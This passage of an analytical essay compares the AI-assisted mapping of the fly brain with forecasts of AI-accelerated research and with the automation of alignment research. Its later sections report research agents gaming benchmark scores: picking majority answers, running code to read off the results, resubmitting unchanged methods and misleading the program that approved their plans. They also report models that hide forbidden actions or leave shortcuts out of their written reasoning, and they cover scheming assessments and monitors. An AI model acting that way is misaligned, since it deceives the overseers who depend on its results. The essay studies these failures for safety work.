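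Lappalainen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their 50 networks, which had the same wiring and learned the same task, reached different settings. They write that neither a circuit's wiring nor its task alone is enough to determine how it works. Using both narrowed the possibilities greatly, but several networks could still make good predictions for different reasons.

The second test addresses much of this criticism, because a model that gets the causes wrong will probably mispredict what happens when someone silences a neuron. That is why the simulation's correct prediction about the antenna-cleaning circuit is convincing. But scientists can't run the test without silencing neurons in living animals and recording the results, so redefining understanding as prediction doesn't remove the shortage of experiments. It may even worsen the shortage, since a model of a whole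 brain would need far more checking than an explanation of one circuit.

Some neuroscientists will also want an explanation they can follow. A model as complicated as a fly's brain that predicted the fly's behaviour perfectly would be very useful for planning experiments or testing drugs, but people still wouldn't understand why flies court as they do. Small models such as the fly simulation offer some prediction and some explanation, because a person can silence one simulated neuron and see which path the signal takes.

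### Nobody has counted the discoveries

None of these studies measured whether discovery got faster. They are examples of what a map made possible, and people naturally choose successes as examples.

Counting the papers that used the maps is a start. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite 13 accompanying studies that used FlyWire's data, and three companion papers came out with the male fly's map. These numbers show that many laboratories found the maps useful immediately, but teams that help make a map often time their papers to appear with it. A count also doesn't measure how many of these findings scientists would have made by tracing one circuit at a time.

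The fly maps offer a better comparison because they covered different parts of the brain at different times. The half-brain map of 2020 left out most of the visual system and the region that processes taste, and finished maps of those areas came only with FlyWire. For about four years, some fly researchers had a wiring diagram for their part of the brain and others mostly didn't. Someone could count how many circuits each group explained and tested in living flies before 2020, between 2020 and 2024, and afterwards. If maps speed up discovery, the first group should have pulled ahead after 2020 and the second should have started to catch up after 2024.

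The comparison would be imperfect because laboratories could correct and use FlyWire's neurons years before the map was complete, and researchers already studied some brain regions more than others. It would also have to count tested explanations separately from newly described cell types and connections, which the maps produce almost automatically.

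## What does the case imply for forecasts of AI-accelerated science?

Software cut the labour of tracing a fly neuron perhaps 24-fold, but projects took about as long as before, and nobody has measured whether discovery sped up. A forecaster who knew only the 24-fold figure would have expected projects to finish sooner than they did. Forecasters are likely to make the same mistake in any science where AI takes over one task and people still run slow experiments. Connectomics is a poorer guide to the effects of general AI agents, which might take over the remaining tasks too. In 2026, mathematics and AI research both sped up in ways that connectomics never did.

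### From a faster task to a faster field

Forecasters often estimate how much AI speeds up one task, work out how much more a researcher then gets done, and convert that into the speed of the whole field. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this for the AI company Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor there added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work, so eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

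AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. On these estimates, an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the speed of progress. Kwa presents them as personal estimates, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

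Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, estimating how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. The estimate is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Kwa's exponents require only 3.5 times for the same doubling. Cotra's figure is higher partly because it treats larger training runs as a separate source of progress that researchers don't speed up. The choice of formula can therefore change a forecast as much as new data would.

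### Research as a chain of tasks

In Kwa's formula, enough extra code can make a researcher as productive as you like. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes a model with a ceiling. Benjamin Jones, an economist, treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to one result:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ < 0

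Here r is how much of a task gets done, and θ sets how strongly the neglected tasks hold back the rest. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and doing a lot of one task could make up for doing little of many others. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one rises to 100, the ordinary average rises to 50.5, but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.98 and stays below 2 however much that task improves.

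Jones then asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide its money. Suppose a group of tasks that takes a share p of the spending becomes s times cheaper. Progress per dollar rises by a factor of

G = [(1 − p) + p × s^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

The first term is the spending that AI does not affect, and the second is the spending it reduces. Jones derives the formula for tasks that machines already do, but the algebra is the same for any group of tasks that gets cheaper. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, b is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's law. At θ = −1, b is ½. The laboratory can then partly substitute cheaper tasks for the others, so the gain is larger but still has a limit.

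An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1. The amount of code written at Anthropic provides a rough check. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding originally took half their time, making it instant could at most double the amount of code they wrote. That amount rose eightfold, so Kwa concludes that AI research is not that rigid. The extra code might also be worth much less than the old code.

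The table applies the formula to the connectomics figures. The first two rows use the 84-fold reduction in proofreading that PATHFINDER's developers think possible. The last two use the 24-fold saving over hand tracing. The shares of work in those two rows are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how neuroscientists divide their time.

| What gets cheaper | Gain, tasks in fixed proportions | Gain, θ = −1 |
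|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a mouse brain, 95% of the cost, 84-fold | 16-fold | 42-fold |
| Proofreading a mouse brain, 86% of the cost, 84-fold | 6.7-fold | 18-fold |
| Tracing, half the work of explaining a circuit, 24-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Tracing, a fifth of the work of explaining a circuit, 24-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

For making a map, the fixed-proportions column is probably closer to the truth, since proofreading can't replace a missing image. Some substitution is possible, because Janelia paid for cleaner images to reduce the correction needed. For people who use maps to explain a circuit, the gain is small in both columns, between 1.2-fold and 2.8-fold, even though the saving looks enormous to the people who make the maps.

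Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model research as four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. They multiply the productivities of the four stages to get scientific productivity. A connectome mostly helps with the third stage, by showing which neurons are worth testing. In the earlier illustration, a map let scientists find nine of ten relevant cell types in 20 tests instead of 180. In the model, this gives nine times as many findings per scientist, although no single test got faster.

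The two models' results differ so much because a map can help in two ways. Saving tracing time shortens one stage but leaves the slow ones unchanged, so the gain soon reaches Jones's ceiling. A map can also help people choose better experiments, which raises the yield of a slow stage. Forecasters who count only hours saved will miss this second effect, which was probably more important for fly neuroscience.

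### The argument for modest gains

Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain a bottleneck for about the next ten years. By judgement they mean weighing conflicting aims, spotting what matters in a particular context and guessing at causes, especially where data are scarce. They don't rule out AI eventually matching people at this, but they consider it the hardest part of science to automate. They also expect slow physical steps such as experiments and clinical trials to delay results, and laboratories to need years to train people and reorganise their work around the new tools.

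Past tools offer some evidence that speeding up one task speeds up a whole field by much less. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand economies thousands of times faster. Microscopes and telescopes improve on human eyes by an even larger factor. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved one important step in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

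Bottlenecks can also slow progress twice, first within each field and then across the economy, where the slowest sectors limit total output. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation leaves output only 4 percent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. Jones adds that progress may be faster at first than later. In economic growth and computer chips, each advance seems to make the next one harder.

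Connectomics fits this account well, since the remaining limits were imaging, animal experiments, funding and human judgement once tracing became cheap. But these models assume that human judgement will stay scarce, and the people who expect large gains reject that assumption.

### The argument for large gains

Jones's equation can also produce enormous gains. Suppose θ is −1, machines start with a third of research spending, and AI gains unlimited ability at whatever it does. If it automates a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, progress becomes four times faster. If it automates nine-tenths, progress becomes 225 times faster. A tenfold gain requires AI to automate about half. The number of tasks automated matters far more than how well AI does any one of them, which is why much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will automate.

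Connectomics software could do very few research tasks. A flood-filling network can trace neurons, but it can't read a paper, repair its own code or plan an experiment. A general agent can in principle move to whichever task has become the slowest, and a company can run thousands of copies day and night. Connectomics budgets were also small. Twenty-nine proofreaders worked on the male fly connectome, many of them part-time, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

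In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that abundant labour can overcome the limits set by fixed inputs. NormalCorp is an AI company whose 4,000 researchers work for a year with 10 million H100s, a common AI chip. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than NormalCorp's median, who work for only one week with 500 million H100s, so the total computing is about the same.

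Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They also imagine AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 AI researchers as good as the world's best, 50 years to work and the same total computing. If going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp would slow progress at least tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least a similar factor. Their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that computing is the limit would need to explain why losing labour would slow progress so much more than adding labour would speed it up.

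One explanation is that companies already balance the two. In the same way, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop but gains little from having a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this applies, because the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without any sign that today's mix is special. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggested that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that their number has not grown. Results from tiny models may teach researchers little about large ones.

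The symmetry also weakens outside computing. SlowLab, a hypothetical fly laboratory with a fifth of the usual scientists and a fiftieth of the time, would achieve very little because its staff would have too little time both to think and to breed and dissect flies. AI researchers without robots could supply only the thinking, so SlowLab's losses overstate what AI could add.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. They thought AI could catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and design smaller ones, which would let researchers learn more from the same chips. Some expected only a small effect.

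### What the proofreading tools show

The two sides disagree about whether AI will automate the remaining tasks, how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and whether people can check AI's work with little effort. The proofreading tools that laboratories have built since 2018 are relevant to all three questions.

Laboratories automated the remaining tasks, but slowly. Google had a very good segmentation method in 2018, but software could not repair splits well until RoboEM and Autoproof in 2024 and 2025, even though each repair is a yes-or-no decision about whether two fragments belong together. Software that detects merges was approaching human accuracy only in 2026. At each step, people had to notice the next bottleneck, collect thousands of human corrections and build a new program.

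By mid-2026, general models had not shortened the wait between automating one task and the next. The two that Li and colleagues tested were too inaccurate to proofread without special training. But the test covered only judging pictures. Nobody tested whether an agent could gather the corrections and train a specialised network, as the engineers did. If agents can do that well, the wait could fall from years to weeks, and the connectomics record would be a poor guide to how long future waits will last.

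Extra thinking sometimes replaced physical work, as when SmartEM saved microscope time by rescanning only selected spots. The fly simulation gives the best measure of how much physical work can be replaced. The proboscis test of 106 neuron types took 1,060 flies. If Shiu and colleagues had tested only the 11 types the simulation picked out, they would have used 110 flies and still found 10 of the 14 types that mattered.

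That is a tenfold reduction in experiments with four findings lost, though the circuit is unusually simple and well studied. Reasoning has replaced far fewer experiments on the worm, even though its wiring diagram is complete.

Checking took little work when errors were small and easy to sample, as in the audit of Autoproof's joins. Merge errors are harder to check for because they are so rare that even an accurate program's warnings would mostly be false alarms. Claims about what a circuit does take the most work to check, because someone has to test them in living animals.

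Software has a similar problem. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on real programming tasks and found that its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. When automatic tests cover only part of what people want, people still have to do most of the checking.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but that usually means reading a few lines instead of a long proof. Writing a proof in Lean used to take a lot of work, but AI can now translate ordinary proofs into it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this is changing the field.

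*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI helped resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is at least 68 times the earlier average rate. At the same pace, the remaining problems would be resolved in about another year. The results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic employee found with the company's internal models.

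A low success rate is also tolerable when a program can reject the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. The model produced results for about one problem in eleven. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, and 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. For a fly laboratory, having to run eleven experiments for each finding would be a substantial burden.

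A month before that release, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to value understanding: mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do further things, some of them useful. Aaronson adds that this reason doesn't hold if people are happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well.

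Neuroscientists are in a similar position with the fly's wiring diagram, which arrived well before anyone could explain what most of it does. But a proof settles a question mathematicians had already asked, while the wiring diagram mostly helps neuroscientists ask better ones. Mathematics therefore supports forecasts of large gains in fields that need little except thinking and where right answers are easy to recognise. Jones likewise thinks enormous gains are possible in pure mathematics and software, but expects more modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

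### Measuring the effect on AI research

AI research lies between the two, since its experiments run on computers but are expensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) unless another source is cited.

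METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

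METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. New techniques can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

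Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which someone comparing AI research with connectomics would want to see. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

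AECI has some of the same weaknesses as run length in connectomics. It measures a product that developers know how to score, and METR considers its link to less well-defined work uncertain. Even so, a doubling measured across a whole company's output is much stronger evidence of a faster field than anything connectomics has produced. The doubling also surprised some forecasters who take fast progress seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

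Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they are now hard to run. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa reports that METR has since been unable to run a comparable trial because developers prefer not to work without AI. The strongest experimental result is therefore about tools that are almost two years out of date.

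Surveys do not fill the gap well. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold productivity gain in March 2026, and some gave figures as high as twelvefold in informal polls in October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave the polls little weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim to mean that AI is as useful as giving every employee four hours of working time, including for meetings and thinking, for each hour that passes, and calls this very unlikely.

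### How much one case can show

People use connectomics as a case study because the software worked and the projects kept unusually good records. Fields where AI tools failed leave no comparable record, so the case may make large task savings look more common than they are. It may also overstate how much labour AI leaves for people. Predicting a protein's shape, for example, leaves people far less to do because it needs no large team of proofreaders.

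The counterfactual is also unclear. Without software, people would probably never have mapped the whole fly brain, so there is no manual completion date from which to calculate a calendar speedup. The useful comparison would be between fly neuroscience with a complete map and fly neuroscience with a few hand-traced circuits, but we can observe only the first.

Microscopes and funding improved along with the software. Google supplied computing and engineers, and Janelia could pay proofreaders for years, so crediting AI with all the progress would exaggerate its effect. It would also be unfair to blame AI for the field's slow pace, because a project that waits years for its next grant would be slow with any software.

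The last limit, and the most important for forecasts, is that nearly all the evidence concerns tools built for one task. It shows that a huge saving on one task can leave a field's pace almost unchanged, which refutes any forecast that simply equates the two. It can't show how often that happens, or what effect a system would have if it could take on the next task by itself.

### A procedure for forecasters

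A forecaster can make the same calculation for another field in five steps.

1. List the tasks between a question and an accepted answer. Include waiting for equipment, approval and funding.

2. Find each task's share of the time or money, from records if possible. For a forecast of dates, also note which tasks can overlap.

3. Estimate the saving on each task from timed work, with the best existing method as the baseline and the same quality of result. The developers in METR's trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, so their impressions were no substitute for a clock.

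4. Add the time people will spend checking AI's work, including work that turns out to be wrong.

5. Ask what people will do with the savings. They may finish sooner, spend less or attempt something larger.

The table applies the first four steps to an imaginary four-year study of one fly circuit. The number of weeks for each task is an assumption.

| Task | Weeks by hand | Saving | Weeks with AI | Weeks of checking |
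|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the circuit | 100 | 24-fold | 4 | 10 |
| Experiments on living flies | 80 | none | 80 | 0 |
| Analysis and writing | 20 | 3-fold | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | | 91 | 14 |

The study takes 105 weeks instead of 200, a 1.9-fold speedup. Without the checking, the speedup would be 2.2-fold. Making the tracing software another ten times better would save less than four weeks, whereas a map that let the scientist skip half of the experiments would save 40.

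The fifth step is the hardest to quantify. Connectomics teams used nearly all of their savings to map more neurons, so a forecast that assumed the map would stay the same size would have been wrong about both the cost and the date. When work gets easier, people also take on less valuable tasks. In a survey by METR (2026), people said that AI had made them about three times faster but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, partly because they now did extra tasks that had not been worth doing before. Forecasters should therefore count the findings that people would have wanted anyway, and leave out extra output made only because it became easy.

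## Does the lesson carry over to AI alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They train unwanted behaviour out of models, test whether the training worked and study what happens inside the models.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the work that makes models more capable. If safety research stayed at its old pace, companies would know less about each new model than about the last. Anthropic gives this as a reason for automating alignment research, since safety work has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

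The lesson from connectomics carries over to part of alignment research. AI agents can already reduce faults that a benchmark measures, and people can check the results much as they check a join between two pieces of a neuron. But connectomics is a poor guide to judging whether a new, more capable model is safe, because there are no verified answers to compare against and checking a model can change the errors it makes.

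### The plan

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a version of the plan and then criticises it.

1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal.

2. The agents gather evidence about whether the next generation of agents is safe. If it is, that generation does the same for its successor and takes over a larger share of the research.

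3. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. The plan depends on steps small enough that each model can align the next. Early on, people choose what to study and weigh the evidence. Later they act more like a funder reading reports from the projects it supports.

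### What agents have done so far

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

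The ceiling is how well the strong model would do if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, then the score is 0.75, because the student gains 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method,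 but proofreading software has the same weakness on unfamiliar tissue.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score.

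For each fault, Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40 percent, but its geometric mean would be zero. Agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every benchmark. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

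The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team then used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated scenarios meant to provoke misbehaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven. Each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck.

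More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does report that people still play a pivotal role in AI-run research, particularly in coming up with ideas, but that study was about creating benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their agents finished ones. Agents may need little help finding ways to score well on a benchmark but still need people to decide what it should measure.

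### Right answers and disputed cases

Connectomics has a ground truth because an axon that is broken in the reconstruction continues on the far side of the gap, and the images usually show where. If two proofreaders disagree about a join, a third can look at the same images, which settles most disputes.

The ten faults in the August experiment are similar, because someone has already written questions for which the right behaviour is known, and anyone can run the trained model on them again. A few of the scores depend on an AI judge that reads the model's answers, but a person can read them too.

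Nobody has such answers about whether a more capable model will do serious harm. Developers can't find out by releasing it somewhere dangerous, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the new model.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people agree on which pictures do. Most proofreading decisions are like this. Alignment research also includes fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, so a second expert may only repeat the first one's mistake.

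### Shared errors, and errors that spread

Errors in a brain map are not fully independent either, because the same software loses thin twigs all over the fly's brain. But a team can measure that loss by checking a random sample, and a mistake like one of Autoproof's false joins usually doesn't spread to the rest of the map.

Copies of one AI model tend to come up with similar ideas. In the August experiment, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of those for power seeking used one family of training methods. Without different starting points, Anthropic's nine agents also settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Agreeing on a method isn't an error in itself, but if the method has a hidden flaw, a thousand more copies of the agent are unlikely to notice it.

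This matters most when someone adds the evidence up. Suppose agents write ten papers on whether a new model is scheming. Each result is twice as likely if the model is safe, and the assessors start at even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

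0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5 percent,

about fifty times higher, though nothing in any single paper has changed. Bowkis and colleagues think such links between papers will often be unknown, and note that human researchers and reviewers share biases too.

Mistakes in alignment research can also spread. If agents design a faulty measure of honesty, every method they later develop to raise scores on it inherits the fault. Errors spread further through the plan's chain of generations, because a scheming model that passes its assessment would help assess its successor. If each assessment independently had a 5 percent chance of passing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such failure over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The closest equivalent in connectomics is a merge error that joins several neurons into one useless object, which proofreaders can cut apart afterwards.

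### Reading the circuits of a neural network

Interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes, is the part of alignment research closest to connectomics. Both fields try to work out what circuits do from their parts and connections. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues separately that brain maps would themselves help alignment, by showing how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce people's social instincts.)

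Interpretability researchers who have a copy of a network start with much of what fly neuroscientists lack. They know every connection and its exact strength without having to trace anything. They can record every artificial neuron on any input, switch one off and run the same input again. The remaining job is to work out what the parts do, which is still slow in neuroscience.

AI now does much of the labelling. A language model writes a description of what makes a neuron fire, and researchers judge the description by how well it predicts the neuron's behaviour. For example, the label "mentions of ships" is good if the neuron fires on new passages about ships and not on passages about cooking. The neuron's actual activity serves as ground truth and takes almost no effort to collect. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes recent work of this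 kind by the company Goodfire.

The reported share of interpretable neurons has risen a great deal. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), writes that an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the difference doesn't show how much the labelling software improved. Cammarata warns that the newer estimate depends on what counts as a single job and on how much weak activity is included.

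A label can also fail its test because the test is poor. One neuron responds to the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. Closer inspection showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before the point where the neuron fired.

Cammarata's essay also revisits a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image network in 2019. The circuit seemed to spread a car detector across unrelated dog neurons. It became a standard example for the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and many researchers built second networks to separate those concepts. Cammarata now thinks the circuit was misread and that no later part of the network uses the combination of neurons in which the car detector was supposedly hidden. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and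 others may not accept it. Either way, people could inspect every connection in the circuit for years without settling what it meant, while disputes over whether two pieces of axon join rarely last that long.

Another method translates a network's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the internal activity at a given point, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training improves both copies together, rewarding them for bringing the rebuilt list closer to the original. Anthropic reports that the early descriptions were uninformative and got better as the reconstruction improved.

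The score needs no human labels. But it measures how much useful information the text carries, so a false detail doesn't lower the score if the second copy ignores it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with which part of the network researchers examine. Researchers therefore need to confirm a finding in some other way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it in its output, and the team checked such findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those that could read the descriptions did better than those using other tools.

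Complete explanations have been harder to reach. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

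Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what models write, including their written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why.

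Anthropic already uses translations of internal activity in monitors for its working systems, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Fly teams similarly released maps with millions of unattached fragments. They could report how complete the maps' connectivity was, whereas interpretability researchers have no agreed figure for how much of a model they have explained.

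### Errors that adapt to the checker

The most important difference between connectomics and alignment research is that a trained model's errors may adapt to the checker, because training reinforces whatever the checker approves. Segmentation errors, such as those caused by a fold in a tissue section, don't depend on who will look for them, so a better proofreader finds more of them and a random sample gives a fair estimate of the rest.

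Training on reviewers' verdicts can make an agent's research reports look far better than they are, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose the reports contain 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 92 errors and miss 28. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. In the next batch, reviewers find 11 errors and miss 19. The reports have improved, but the errors reviewers find have fallen by 88 percent while the ones they miss have fallen by only about a third.

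Training can also make the hidden errors more common. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning had reduced openly discussed shortcuts by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Agents that do research can also try to raise a score without doing the work. In Anthropic's test, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to judge whether pieces of code were correct, but realised it could run them and read off the answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. A flood-filling network can't do anything like this because it can only fill in voxels.

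Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the winning methods involved cheating. But the 2.4 percent includes only cases that a monitoring program flagged and the same model that powered the agents confirmed, so nobody knows how many were missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a benchmark for locating this kind of cheating, and current research agents do poorly on it.

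Janelia could have added Autoproof's test decisions to its training data and then collected new ones that tested it just as well. But in alignment, once training rewards a model for passing one kind of test, new tests of that kind may also become less informative. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about the text translations, because rewarding a model for internal activity that reads as harmless would encourage it to satisfy the reader. Alignment researchers therefore have to keep some of their best checks out of training, which connectomics teams have much less reason to do.

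### The optimists' case

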